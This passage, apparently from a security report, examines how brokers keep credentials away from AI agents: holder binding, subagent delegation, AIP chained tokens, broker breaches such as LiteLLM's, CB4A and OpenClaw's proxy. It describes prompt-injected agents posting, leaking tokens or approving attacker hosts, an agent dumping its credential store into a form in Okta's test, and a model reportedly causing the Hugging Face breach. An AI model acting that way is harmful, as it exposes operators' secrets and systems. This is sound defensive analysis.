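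## Who may present a handle, and passing handles to subagents

If a broker redeems a handle for anyone who presents it, the handle is a bearer credential for that broker. Holder binding prevents this by restricting each handle to one identified agent, session or process. The broker therefore has to identify the caller, which gets harder when one agent can start another.

### How a broker identifies its caller

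Some brokers don't check who is calling. A tool server that holds a GitHub token and accepts calls from anyone lets every caller use that token. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers by the security company Knostic, which found that all of them lacked authentication. MCP now supports OAuth but doesn't require it.

The simplest check is a shared password, like the client password for Tokenizer. It proves only that the caller knows the password, so if five agents use the same one, the broker can't distinguish between them and its log doesn't show which one made a request. Infisical, which makes software for managing secrets, has the agent authenticate to its proxy with a session token that expires. A thief who can reach the proxy can use a stolen token, but only until it expires.

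A broker can instead rely on network position, like the proxy described in Docker's *Credentials*, which serves any matching request from the sandbox. The agent's code doesn't have to present anything that could be copied. But a malicious package in the sandbox can use the proxy just as the agent's own script can. SPIFFE, a set of standards for giving running programs identities, allows identification by IP address only where the network makes the address reliable, such as on a connection that never leaves the machine.

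An attacker can trick a legitimate program into making a request, so even a reliable address can mislead about who is behind it. SPIFFE therefore requires every request to include a fixed extra field, which an attacker who controls only the web address can't add. This does little to stop a hijacked agent, which can add any field to its requests.

On a single machine, the operating system can identify the calling process, as it does for CapSeal. The caller can't fake this identification, but the broker must still determine which processes belong to the agent. Each shell command usually starts a new process, and the system reuses the numbers of processes that have ended. A newer SPIFFE interface, for programs that fetch identities on behalf of others, therefore requires the server to verify the process itself and stop serving it when it ends. Process numbers also can't identify a caller across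 machines, because the same number may refer to a different program on each one.

Workload identity solves that last problem by giving a running program (a workload) a signed identity that a remote broker can check. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, describe how SPIRE, the reference implementation of SPIFFE, does this. For the support agent, it would work like this:

1. The operator registers an identity, such as `spiffe://acme.example/agent/support`, and the properties a program must have to receive it. These can include its user account and a digest of its container image.
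2. The agent's program asks a SPIRE service on the same machine for an identity.
3. The service inspects the process and compares it with the registered properties.
4. If they match, the service issues a short-lived certificate or signed token.
5. The program presents this to the broker, which checks the signature.

A copy of the certificate is useless without the private key, but one of the token forms is a bearer credential.

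| Method | What the broker checks | Who else could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Shared password | Knowledge of a string | Anyone who copies it and can reach the broker |
| Network position | Which machine or sandbox sent the request | Every program there |
| Operating system | Which local process opened the connection | Any code running in that process |
| Workload identity | A signed statement about the program | Anyone who copies the token, or the certificate and its key |

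None of these methods detects a hijacked agent. As Otsuka and colleagues point out, workload identity authenticates the container and not what is in it, so the support agent has the same identity before and after it reads a planted comment. SPIRE also identifies processes rather than conversations, so if a harness runs several agents in one process, they share an identity unless the harness adds its own way to distinguish them.

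### The bootstrap problem

An agent with a password for the broker has a bootstrap problem, because it had to get that password from somewhere. If the password came from a vault, the agent needed a credential for the vault, and so on.

SPIFFE solves this problem by assuming that a new program has no secret. The local service that issues identities must not ask its clients to authenticate, so it relies on the operating system or the orchestrator, the software that starts containers, to identify them. For example, the orchestrator can place a private connection to the service inside one container, so that any request over that connection must come from that container. IETF's *Workload Identity* (2026), a draft from the internet's main standards body, describes a similar approach in which the platform running a program signs a credential for it.

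The operator now has to trust the platform instead of protecting a first password. But any code running in the right place can obtain the identity, just as code on a cloud machine can often get keys from the metadata service. So the operator should assume that a hijacked agent can read or request its first credential.

Exposing that credential is safe if a copy is useless outside the agent's sandbox and if using it inside the sandbox gives the agent no access it didn't already have. The broker can meet the first condition by accepting the credential only from that sandbox. The operator has to meet the second by ensuring that the credential opens only this run's handles and can't start new sessions or create other credentials.

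A Tokenizer password meets the first condition if the box also works from only one machine. An operator's API key for an agent platform usually fails the second condition. An earlier version of Anthropic's vault documentation warned that vaults belong to a workspace, so they are available to anyone with an API key for that workspace. Such a key should stay out of the sandbox even if every GitHub token is in the vault.

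Another way to make a copy useless is to require a signature. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) proposes a broker that ties each token to a key pair generated by the agent. The agent signs every request with the private key, so a thief with only the token can't use it. Hartman acknowledges that a thief who takes both the token and the private key can. A hijacked agent can send both to the attacker if they are stored in the same sandbox. Keeping the key in hardware or in a separate process prevents copying, although the agent's code can still request signatures.

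Hartman's preferred design gives the agent a real but short-lived token for the service rather than a sealed handle. For services that can't check the signatures, Hartman has a proxy check them and then add the real credential. This fallback combines sealing with holder binding, so it protects the secret better than the preferred design, but every request must go through the proxy.

SPIFFE's interface for fetching identities on behalf of others could keep even the identity's private key out of the sandbox. A trusted proxy would fetch the certificate and key and use them on the agent's behalf. SPIFFE still classes this interface as incubating.

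### Four ways to give a subagent access

Suppose the support agent starts a subagent, a second agent with its own context, to read 200 older issues and report likely duplicates of issue 412. The support agent's handle lets it read the public repository and add comments and labels to issue 412. The subagent only needs to read issues. Any of the 200 could contain a planted instruction, so the operator should assume that an attacker may control the subagent.

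The parent could copy its handle into the child's instructions. If the broker doesn't check who is calling, the child can then do everything the parent can do with it, including post comments. The parent can't cancel the copy without also cancelling its own handle, and the broker's log shows the same handle for both agents. If the broker accepts the handle only from the parent's session, the copy doesn't work.

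The two agents could also share a sandbox. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* explains that all agents in a Managed Agents session share the sandbox, the files and the vault credentials, but each keeps its own conversation. Operators can still give agents different tool servers. In Anthropic's example, a lead agent delegates to a researcher, and only the researcher can use GitHub's tool server.

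This separation is incomplete. By default, the lead agent can also define new subagents while running, and these get the lead's own tool servers. The operator can't restrict these subagents individually, only turn the feature off. Limiting an agent's tool servers also doesn't limit which placeholders it can use. If the vault supplies a GitHub placeholder to the sandbox, presumably any agent that can run commands there can use it. OpenAI's subagents also share the tools available to the request that started them.

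In a shared sandbox, stopping the child may not end its access, because a program it left running could keep sending requests. Removing the credential cuts off both that program and the parent. The effect on running sessions depends on the provider. Anthropic rechecks credentials periodically, so a deletion takes effect in sessions already running. OpenAI warns that deleting a stored credential doesn't stop a running session, so the operator has to cancel the session separately.

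The logs are also harder to interpret. Anthropic's console shows which agent did what and in what order. A network proxy logs only that a request came from the shared sandbox, and GitHub logs only whose token was used. The operator has to match these records to find out which agent posted a comment.

A third option is for the parent to ask the broker for a narrower handle:

```
holder:   subagent session 31
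parent:   the support agent's handle
allows:   GET /repos/acme/app/issues/...
expires:  in 10 minutes, or when the parent's handle ends
```

The child can now read issues but can't post anything. The parent can revoke the child's handle and keep its own, and the log can record both agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft standard (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), requires logs to identify the agent, any user it acts for, the action and the decision. An investigator can use these records to trace an action to the child and then to whoever started the task.

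The broker has to check that the child's permissions fall within the parent's. This is simple if both are lists of methods and paths on GitHub. It is much harder across several services because the services have no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions, as Otsuka and colleagues note. The broker must also count the child's requests against the parent's quota. Otherwise, a parent limited to one comment could create 50 children and have each post one.

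Finally, the parent could keep the handle and make calls for the child. The parent can stop at any time, but only the parent appears in the broker's log. If the parent's model decides which requests to carry out, a hijacked child can try to get it to post a comment, which makes the parent a confused deputy. The text of all 200 issues would also pass through the parent's context, which defeats much of the purpose of a subagent. The harness can avoid both problems by giving the child a tool that only reads issues and returns the text directly to it.

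| Choice | What the child can do | Can the parent cut it off? | Whom the broker's log names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the handle | Everything the parent can, or nothing if the broker checks the holder | Only by ending its own handle | The parent |
| Share the sandbox | Use any placeholder there, and any tool servers it has | Not reliably, if the child leaves a program running | The sandbox or session |
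| Issue a narrower handle | Read issues | Yes | The child and the parent |
| Make calls for the child | Whatever it can get the parent to do | Yes | The parent |

For the support agent, the narrower handle is the best choice if the broker can issue one. The child's report is still untrustworthy, because it can carry a planted instruction to the parent, which can post comments.

Several narrow handles can also combine to give broad access. Hartman warns that an attacker who controls several agents can combine their permissions. For example, one subagent might be allowed to read a private repository and another to comment on a public issue. If they share files, the first can save the private code and the second can publish it without either exceeding its own permissions. Hartman suggests monitoring for such patterns, but it takes time to establish what normal activity looks like. The operator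 could instead apply Invariant Labs' rule of one repository per session to the whole group of agents.

### Theft and delegation look the same

Holder binding protects agents from one another. If a hijacked child finds the parent's handle in a shared file and tries to use it, the broker refuses because the request comes from the wrong session. The broker also refuses if the parent gave the child its handle on purpose, because in both cases it receives a valid handle from an agent it wasn't issued to. It can tell the two cases apart only if the parent has authorised the child beforehand, as the parent does when requesting a child handle.

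The broker can't fully prevent delegation, because a parent that can communicate with a child can always make calls for it. If the broker enforces holder binding but offers no child handles, developers will probably have the parent relay requests or put both agents in one sandbox. Both workarounds make it harder to limit the child and to tell from the log what the child did. A broker with strict holder binding therefore needs a convenient way to delegate.

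### Passing a sandbox to another agent

In Anthropic's post on Managed Agents, the "brain" is the model with its harness, and the "hands" are the sandboxes and tools it uses. Since no sandbox belongs to a particular harness, the engineers write that "brains can pass hands to one another." They don't explain what happens to any access already attached to a sandbox.

The design suggests that whether access passes from one agent to another depends on the kind of access. An agent that receives a sandbox with a Git repository attached could presumably push code to that repository. Access to tool servers depends on the session token, so it should stay with the session. A handover between agents in the same session changes little, because they already share credentials. But if a release agent could pass its sandbox to a documentation agent in another session, the documentation agent might be able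 to change the product's code without anyone having given it permission.

Reusing a sandbox can also expose the new agent to an attack. A hijacked agent could leave a Git hook in the sandbox, a script that Git runs automatically at certain steps. When the next agent commits a change, the script would run with that agent's access. A cautious operator would give the new agent a fresh sandbox, copy over only the files it needs, and attach credentials according to that agent's own permissions.

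### AIP's chained tokens

Requesting a child handle means contacting the broker for every delegation. The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), which Prakash published in March 2026, lets a parent delegate without doing so. It uses invocation-bound capability tokens, which come in two forms. The compact form is an ordinary signed token for a single step from caller to tool. The chained form grows by one signed block with each delegation. Adapted to the support agent, a chain might contain this:

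```
Block 0   signed by: the company
          allows:    read issues, add comments, add labels
          limits:    at most 3 delegations; expires in 30 minutes

Block 1   signed by: the support agent
          to:        the subagent's public key
          allows:    read issues
          reason:    find duplicates of issue 412
```

The parent generates a key pair for the child, and the public key serves as the child's name, so nobody has to register it. The child sends the whole chain with each call. The tool server looks up the company's public key, verifies every signature and checks the request against every block. If the child adds a block claiming permission to post comments, the check fails because block 1 allows only reading. When the work is done, the child can add a final block with its cost and a hash of its result, although these are the child's own claims.

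A service needs the issuer's secret key to check a macaroon, so any service that can check one can also forge one. AIP avoids this by using public-key signatures. But like a broker that doesn't count children's requests, it doesn't limit the children's combined use. A budget in an AIP token limits only that token, and the server doesn't track spending, so a parent with a $5 budget could give ten children $5 each.

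Prakash tested six attacks, each 100 times, and compared AIP with an ordinary signed token.

| Attack | AIP | Ordinary signed token |
|---|---|---|
| Use a tool outside the granted scope | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delegate more times than allowed | Rejected | Accepted |
| Present an expired token | Rejected | Rejected |
| Present a token signed with the wrong key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delegate without giving a reason | Rejected | Accepted |
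| Alter the token | Rejected | Rejected |

AIP rejected all 600 attempts, but this is closer to six results than 600, because repeating the same signature check should give the same answer. The two attacks that only AIP stopped break rules that ordinary signed tokens don't have. The rule about reasons is easy to satisfy, because any non-empty field passes. The tests show that the software enforces its own rules, but not what happens when an attacker steals a valid token or hijacks an agent and stays within its permissions. Prakash lists both as problems AIP doesn't solve.

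AIP added little delay in tests. Checking a chain of five delegations took less than a millisecond. In ten runs with a parent and a child agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added an average of 2.35 ms to a total of about 2.7 seconds. All the tests ran on one machine, so they leave out the delays of a real network.

### Verifiable tokens and sealed handles

The recipient of an AIP token can read and check it without a broker. This is useful when agents and tool servers belong to different companies that don't share a broker. An outside tool server can't tell from a sealed handle alone what the handle permits or who delegated it.

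An AIP token fails the theft test for sealed handles because, until it expires, someone who copies it may be able to replay it to a server that accepts it. Prakash relies on other protections, such as encrypted connections and one-time values, to prevent this. The parent also can't withdraw a token it has delegated. AIP relies on token lifetimes of under an hour instead. An organisation may publish a list of revoked keys, but neither version of Prakash's software checks it. With a sealed handle, every request goes through the broker, which can refuse the next one.

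GitHub also doesn't accept AIP tokens, so a tool server that checks the chain still needs a GitHub credential to carry out the request. An operator could combine AIP with sealed handles by having the broker check the child's chain before it redeems a handle. The chain would record who delegated what to whom, and the broker would keep the secret and could revoke the child's access at any time.

For holder binding, the broker would also have to make the child sign each request with the private key that matches the last block. The broker would then refuse a thief who had only the chain. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (IETF draft, July 2026) uses similar signatures for the narrower credentials that users delegate to agents. But if the child's key is in a sandbox that the child shares with its parent, either agent can sign as the child, and the log can't show which of them did.

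## The broker as a point of failure

Sealed handles move the secret from the agent to the broker. The broker is an attractive target because it may hold hundreds of credentials, it usually reads decrypted traffic, and it has to accept requests from sandboxes that an attacker may control. If the broker stops working, every agent that depends on it stops working too.

### One key or fifty

Suppose a company runs 50 agents, each with its own readable token, and an attacker has a 1% chance per year of stealing each one, independently of the others. The company loses half a token a year on average. It then moves all 50 tokens to a broker that an attacker has a 0.5% chance per year of breaking into. The average loss falls to a quarter of a token a year, and the yearly chance of any theft falls from about 40% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) to 0.5%. But a break-in at the broker takes all 50 tokens, a loss that was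 almost impossible before.

The percentages are invented, but on average a broker reduces theft whenever it is harder to break into than a single agent. That should be achievable, since a broker is ordinary software that doesn't follow instructions in a GitHub issue. The average doesn't reflect how damaging a rare break-in at the broker would be, because the thief could combine the stolen tokens and the company would have to replace all of them at once.

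The example also understates the risk of letting agents hold credentials, because a machine that runs one program often has credentials for several systems. Hugging Face says its July 2026 intrusion began with a malicious dataset that ran code on a single data-processing worker. The attacker took over the underlying machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and spread into several internal clusters over a weekend. OpenAI later said that one of its models had caused the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Sealed handles on the worker would have left fewer credentials to collect, if the broker ran on a different machine.

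An attacker who controls a broker can steal tokens and, if the broker decrypts traffic, read the customer data in it and change the responses. The attacker could then plant an instruction in a response from GitHub, and it would reach every agent that uses the broker, even one that never reads text from strangers.

### What a break-in yields

Some brokers look up secrets in a vault, while a stateless broker such as Tokenizer decrypts the sealed secret that arrives with each request. This difference matters most when an attacker compromises only part of the broker.

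| What the attacker gets | Vault-backed broker | Stateless broker |
|---|---|---|
| The database | Every stored secret, unless the broker encrypts them and keeps the key elsewhere | Nothing, because there is no database of secrets |
| A copy of the disk | The same, plus any encryption key on the disk | The private key, but no boxes to open with it |
| The running program, for an hour | Every secret the broker may fetch, and an hour of traffic | The private key, the secrets used in that hour, and the traffic |
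| One client | Use of that client's handles | Use of that client's boxes |

Encryption helps a vault-backed broker in the first row of the table. OneCLI, a gateway for agents, encrypts its stored credentials and decrypts each one only when a request needs it. The running program still needs the key, so encryption doesn't protect the credentials from an attacker who controls that program.

After a break-in, the operator of a vault has to replace every secret in it. The operator of a stateless broker has to replace the key pair, every secret used since the attack began, and any other secret whose box the attacker could have found. Since few operators know where every old box is, they may have to replace every secret too.

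### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets programs call language models from many providers in one format. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* notes that companies also use it to manage API keys centrally. The gateway keeps the providers' real keys and gives each client a "virtual key", which works as a handle.

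On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of the LiteLLM package on PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, where they were available for about 40 minutes. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, then encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own.

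LiteLLM's founders describe the cause in their *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). LiteLLM's build system ran the security scanner Trivy without pinning its version, and ended up running a compromised one. Every build step shared one environment, which held the long-lived tokens for publishing releases, so the scanner could read those tokens even though it didn't need them.

Sealed handles would have helped at two points. If the publishing token had been a handle bound to the publishing job, the scanner could not have read or used it. If an agent's sandbox had installed the malicious package, the environment variables would have contained placeholders instead of real keys. But handles would not have protected a gateway that ran the malicious code, because a gateway needs the real keys.

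Hartman uses the incident as an example of the harm from concentrating long-lived credentials in one process, and gives an estimate that the whole campaign stole more than 300 GB of credentials and affected about 500,000 corporate identities. The incident is weaker evidence about central gateways than this suggests. LiteLLM's hosted service was unaffected, and so was its official container image, because the image fixes the versions of its dependencies. The malicious code could run on any machine that had installed the package, including machines where other software had installed it automatically.

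LiteLLM has since begun separating its tests, security scans and publishing into isolated environments, and replacing the stored publishing tokens with short-lived ones.

### A hole in the key check

A second incident involved the gateway itself. On 20 April, LiteLLM published an advisory for a flaw that let attackers exploit the gateway without logging in. In late March, Dholakia and Jaff had written that their investigation had so far found no way to do this.

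When a client presents a virtual key, the gateway looks it up in a database. In the affected versions, the gateway pasted the key directly into the text of the database query. *CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026) describes how an attacker could send a "key" containing a quotation mark, which ended the text meant to hold the key, so the database treated the rest of the input as part of the query. Because the lookup happened before the gateway had decided whether to admit the caller, anyone who could reach the gateway could use this SQL injection to read the tables of virtual keys, provider credentials and configuration settings.

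Clark's team at the security company Sysdig saw the first attempt to exploit the flaw about 36 hours after the advisory appeared in GitHub's global database. The attacker went straight to those three tables and knew how LiteLLM capitalised their names. Clark saw no sign that the attacker used any stolen keys. On 8 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, according to the official record kept by MITRE (2026). Dholakia and Jaffer say in their *Security Update* that the practical impact depends on the network, the database's permissions and what the database contains.

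The clients in this case already had handles, so sealing could not have helped. By default, LiteLLM doesn't tie a handle (a virtual key) to a particular source, so a thief could use one from any machine that could reach the gateway. A stateless broker would have had no table of provider credentials for an attacker to read.

LiteLLM fixed the SQL injection flaw by passing the key to the database separately from the query. Unlike prompt injection, SQL injection can be fully prevented, because a database can keep data and instructions apart.

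### Requests from a hostile client

A broker for agents should be designed to withstand attacks from its own clients. In June 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that attackers were exploiting another LiteLLM flaw, which let any authenticated user run commands on the gateway's machine. Two functions for previewing a tool server accepted the server's full configuration, including the command to start it. A hijacked agent with a virtual key would count as an authenticated user, so one planted issue could have exposed every provider key on the gateway. Upgrading to version 1.83.7 fixes both this flaw and the SQL injection.

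Other brokers have let clients influence where they send their own credentials. One runs on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, and replaces references beginning with `vault:` with real secrets. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Bank-Vaults/Vault-Secrets-Webhook package* (2026), the broker took the vault's address from the same configuration entry as the reference. Without breaking into the broker, anyone allowed to create such an entry could name their own server as the vault and choose which service account's token the broker fetched and sent there.

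HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2026-28* (2026) reports a similar flaw in its Vault Secrets Operator, which brings secrets from Vault into Kubernetes. A customer with limited permissions could make the operator read files from its own file system and send them to an address the customer chose. In both cases, the programs needed destination binding for their own logins, with someone other than the client fixing the vault's address.

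A forwarded header can also expose a credential. CraftedSignal's *Vault Token Leak via Authorization Header Forwarding* (2026) describes a flaw in Vault that sent a client's Vault token to a login plugin. This happened when the operator had configured Vault to pass the Authorization header to the plugin and the client used that header to log in to Vault. Tokenizer avoids this by stripping its own headers before forwarding a request.

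A parsing mistake can also undo a handle's limits without exposing any secret. agentgateway, an open-source gateway, can turn a tool call into a web request. Until version 0.12.0, it did not sanitize the values it put into the request, so a client could add headers, query parameters or parts of a path, according to a GCVE advisory (2026). If the support agent's tool expects an issue number, an attacker might supply `412/lock` instead, and GitHub would receive a request for a different action that the operator never meant to allow.

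Even a proxy built for sandboxed agents can have such flaws. NIST's *CVE-2026-65085 Detail* describes an output-encoding error in the part of NVIDIA's OpenShell that handles calls to language models. NIST warns that the error might let an attacker read or alter data, but does not mention credentials.

### Hugging Face Spaces in 2024

Platforms that store secrets for their users had the same problem before agents were common. OECD's *Hugging Face Spaces Platform Breach Exposes Authentication Secrets* (2024) records that on 31 May 2024 Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to Spaces, its service for hosting AI applications. The intruder may have accessed some of the secrets that users had stored there. SecurityWeek's *Secrets Exposed in Hugging Face Hack* reports that the company revoked the Hugging Face tokens among those secrets and advised users to replace their other keys.

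Sealed handles would have protected the secrets if the intruder found them in the running applications, which would have held only placeholders. Handles would have made no difference if the secrets came from the platform's own store, because a broker needs the same kind of store.

After its break-in, Hugging Face added a key management service for the stored secrets, removed tokens shared by a whole organisation, and planned to replace its broad read and write tokens with narrower ones, SC Media reported. Narrow tokens are useful behind any broker because they limit what a thief can do after a break-in.

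### When the broker stops

A broker with 99.9% uptime is down for almost nine hours a year, and during that time none of its agents can log in anywhere. The operator has to decide beforehand whether requests made during an outage should fail or bypass the broker.

Hartman recommends that the broker issue no credentials if the policy service, the vault or the audit log is unavailable. If only the approval service is down, low-risk requests that don't need human approval can continue. In an emergency, two people together can bypass the policy check, for 30 minutes by default. The bypass is logged and must be reviewed afterwards.

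If the broker refuses every request when the audit log fails, a hijacked agent that managed to overload the log could stop all the other agents. Under pressure, staff also create undocumented ways around the broker, which Hartman lists among the main threats to the design. An engineer who pastes a real token into a sandbox during an outage may forget to remove it.

### CB4A's separation of decisions and credentials

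The simplest way to limit the damage from a break-in is to run several brokers. Ten brokers with five tokens each lose five at a time, although a flaw in software they all share could still expose all 50. Hartman's CB4A draft divides a single broker by function instead. One component decides whether to allow a request and never has access to credentials. Another delivers credentials and makes no decisions. For the support agent, it would work like this:

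1. The agent sends a signed request that names GitHub, the action, the repository, a reason and a duration.
2. The decision component checks the agent's workload identity and compares the request with the operator's policy and the agent's usual behaviour. It ignores the reason, so a hijacked agent can't sway this component by writing a persuasive one.
3. It signs an approval, refuses, or asks a person. That person does see the reason, so a persuasive one could still mislead them. The riskiest requests need a person with a security key.
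4. The delivery component checks the approval and fetches the long-lived credential from a vault. It uses this to obtain a short-lived token from GitHub, then erases the long-lived credential from memory.
5. The agent receives the short-lived token and calls GitHub directly.

If the broker gives the agent a token, it is not in the path of ordinary traffic, so it can't read the agent's data, and a token the agent already has keeps working during an outage. But the agent then holds a real credential that it could leak, and the service, rather than the broker, may set how long that credential lasts. Hartman's sample request is for a 60-second credential, but a token from a GitHub App lasts an hour unless the broker revokes it early.

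Hartman writes that a break-in at one component does not yield the other. This is true of the stored credentials, but an attacker who controls the decision component can still sign approvals for anything. If the attacker also controls one agent, the delivery component will send that agent the tokens. An attacker who controls the delivery component doesn't need approvals, because that component has access to the vault. Hartman rates this second break-in as the only critical threat, and accepts that the component must briefly hold the credential in memory each time it obtains a token.

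For services that can't issue short-lived tokens, CB4A falls back on a proxy that adds the real credential. The proxy again reads all the traffic and has to stay available. As a last resort, Hartman allows giving the agent the long-lived credential and scheduling its revocation, but he discourages this.

CB4A is one person's proposal and has no formal status as a standard. Hartman published the only version on 29 March 2026, and it expired on 30 September. The draft has had some influence on working software. In July, agentgateway (2026) used it to introduce credential brokering, but the gateway it described attaches the real credential to each request, which is closer to Hartman's fallback than to his preferred design.

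### Trusted execution environments

An operator can also protect a broker from the machine it runs on by using a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and its administrator. AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves are examples. Before the broker starts work, the hardware computes a digest of its code and signs it. A separate key service compares this digest with the expected one and releases the broker's keys only if the two match. The operator still has to trust the hardware maker's signature and the approved code, which may have flaws. LiteLLM's SQL injection would have worked just as well in a protected area, because the expected digest would have been that of the vulnerable version.

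### The Agent Authenticator

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, November 2026) proposes replacing the stored bearer tokens with passkeys adapted for agents. A separate program, the authenticator, has the machine's secure hardware create a different key pair for each service. The private key never leaves the hardware, and the service stores only the public key, so someone who breaks into the service gets nothing they could use to log in.

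A person limits each key by signing a mandate with their own passkey. For the support agent, a mandate might contain this:

```
agent key:       digest of this agent's public key for GitHub
service:         github.com
actions:         read issues, add comments, add labels in acme/app
ask me first:    close an issue
expires:         in 7 days
```

To log in, the agent requests an action. The harness, rather than the model, supplies the destination, which it reads from the open encrypted connection. The authenticator checks the mandate and signs a statement containing the destination, the action, the service's one-time challenge and a counter. GitHub checks the signature and the mandate, then issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key. If the agent asks to close an issue, the authenticator first sends a description of that action to the person's phone, and the person's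 approval covers only that action.

A planted comment could make the agent contact an attacker's server, but the agent has no key for that server, and the GitHub key produces nothing the server could use elsewhere. Ganesan acknowledges that the comment could still make the agent misuse GitHub in ways the mandate allows.

This design has no central credential store. Somebody who takes over one machine can request signatures there but can't copy the keys or reach those on other machines. The weak point is how the authenticator recognises its agent. Most desktop operating systems can't prove which process asked for a signature, so the authenticator checks whether it launched the process. That check is ordinary software, and an administrator can defeat it. The design also relies on the harness to report the destination accurately. Ganesan has not yet built a full version, so nobody knows how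 it performs or whether people would read the approval requests carefully. The security analysis is also informal.

The proposals ask different things of the services that agents use:

| Design | What the operator still has to trust | What the service has to support |
|---|---|---|
| Broker in a trusted execution environment | The hardware maker and the broker's code | Nothing new |
| CB4A with short-lived tokens | The delivery component, the vault and the agent's care with its token | Short-lived tokens, and signed requests if a stolen token is to be useless |
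| CB4A's proxy | The whole proxy, including its handling of traffic | Nothing new |
| Agent Authenticator | The hardware maker, the harness, the process check and the person approving | Registration of agents' keys and checks on mandates |

The major cloud providers and GitHub already issue short-lived tokens, so CB4A's main design could work with them now, though without signed requests where the service can't verify signatures. The full version of the Agent Authenticator needs more from a service, but Ganesan describes ways to connect it to existing login systems, including OAuth, SSH and Git's credential helpers. If a service supports none of these, the authenticator would obtain an ordinary token through a broker, and the operator would again have to protect a store of bearer credentials.

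## How far current agents use sealed handles

By the end of 2026, an operator can get a broker for almost any kind of agent, but usually has to turn it on or register each secret with it. Anthropic's Managed Agents, OpenAI's `domain_secrets`, Deno's sandboxes and Docker's proxy all keep a registered secret away from the agent, but they don't protect a second copy in a file the agent can read.

| Kind of agent | Where its secrets usually are | Is brokering the default? | What the broker covers |
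|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted agent platforms | The provider's vault, if the operator registers them | Only for registered secrets | Tool servers and HTTPS, and Git on some platforms |
| Local coding agents | Environment variables and files on the developer's machine | No, unless the developer runs the agent in a sandbox such as Docker's | In Docker's sandbox, HTTPS and SSH signatures |
| Personal agents, such as OpenClaw | Files and databases on the machine that runs the agent | No | In OpenClaw, HTTPS on the standard port |
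| Local MCP servers | Environment variables, often set from a configuration file | The server makes the calls, but the agent may be able to read the file | Whatever the server's developer has built |
| Remote MCP servers | The server's own storage | Yes, if the server has its own token for the outside service | Whatever the server's developer has built |

Hosted platforms have an advantage because the provider controls the sandbox and its network, so it can install the proxy's certificate and route traffic through the proxy once for all its customers. But outsiders have little evidence of how well these brokers work. Kenney and colleagues did not verify the encryption, the separation between customers or the completeness of the audit log, even for their own company's vault.

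A local coding agent usually runs under the developer's own account, so it can read most of what the developer can. Personal agents have similar access, and can often use email and chat accounts too.

### OpenClaw's optional proxy

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that launched in November 2025. Users give it instructions through chat apps such as Telegram. Its central program, the gateway, receives the messages and can run commands for the agent.

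In OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy*, the operator can save a value in two ways. An "agent-readable" value goes into the environment of the agent's commands in plaintext. A "protected" value stays out of that environment, and nobody can display it again after saving it. The agent's commands can use protected values only through a proxy, which is off by default. Once the support agent's token is in the store, the operator would turn on the proxy like this:

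```
openclaw secrets store set GITHUB_TOKEN --allow-host api.github.com
openclaw config set secrets.egressProxy.enabled true --strict-json
openclaw gateway restart
```

The first command is necessary because the proxy never releases a secret from the store unless it has an approved host. After the restart, the variable in the agent's environment contains an encrypted placeholder. When a command sends a request, the proxy checks that this process may use the placeholder and that the host exactly matches an approved one. It then decrypts the placeholder and puts the real token in the request.

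This is strong holder binding. Each process has its own random password for the proxy, and its access ends when it exits, so a copied placeholder is useless on another machine. But a program the agent leaves running in the background keeps its access until it exits or somebody stops it.

The proxy is weaker against reflection because it replaces placeholders with real credentials in web addresses and request bodies as well as headers. A hijacked support agent could therefore publish the real token by putting its placeholder in a comment. According to OpenClaw, its host rule doesn't stop an approved service from returning a credential.

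When the proxy refuses a host, its error message includes the secret's name and the exact command to approve that host. This helps an operator who has made a mistake. But if the agent's shell can run the command, a hijacked agent could approve an attacker's server for its next run. The operator should therefore prevent the agent from running OpenClaw's administrative commands.

The proxy serves only commands that the gateway runs itself. Commands in OpenClaw's sandbox or on a remote machine get neither the placeholders nor the proxy settings, so an operator who isolates the agent's commands can't use this proxy for them and may be tempted to put a readable token in the sandbox instead. OpenClaw has separate brokers for set-up jobs and model calls on some rented cloud machines.

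Turning on the proxy doesn't remove older copies of a secret. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* advises operators to assume that anything in the program's data directory may contain secrets. The main configuration file can contain tokens, a database holds the OAuth tokens for tool servers, and session transcripts can include anything a user has pasted. A threat model of OpenClaw by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, notes that the program stored OAuth tokens and API keys in unencrypted JSON files. OpenClaw has since moved some credentials into databases and recommends full-disk encryption. Encryption protects the files on a stolen laptop that is switched off, but on a running one the operating system decrypts them for any program with permission to read them.

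OpenClaw lets operators replace a key in its configuration with a reference to a secret stored elsewhere. According to its documentation from May 2026, this is optional for each credential, and plaintext keys still work. The documentation describes a migration as complete only when OpenClaw's audit command finds no plaintext and any credentials that can't be moved are protected separately. It also warns about backups and old generated files.

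### Okta's pie-shop form

An agent may disclose credentials it can read even if nobody asks for them. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes tests of OpenClaw at Okta, which sells software for managing the access of people and agents. Kirk and Daly built a website for an invented pie business and told the agent to fill in its inquiry form, which asked for an email address and other routine details. The agent's system prompt mentioned that it had access to a credential management tool, but did not tell it to reveal anything.

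The agent put its entire credential store in the email field, as a comma-separated list that included email addresses, passwords, API keys and GitHub tokens. If the store had held placeholders, the same mistake would have given the website's owner nothing usable.

The test used dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Kirk and Daly don't report how many times they ran it, so the result shows that such a leak can happen but not how often. A stronger model would be much less likely to make this mistake.

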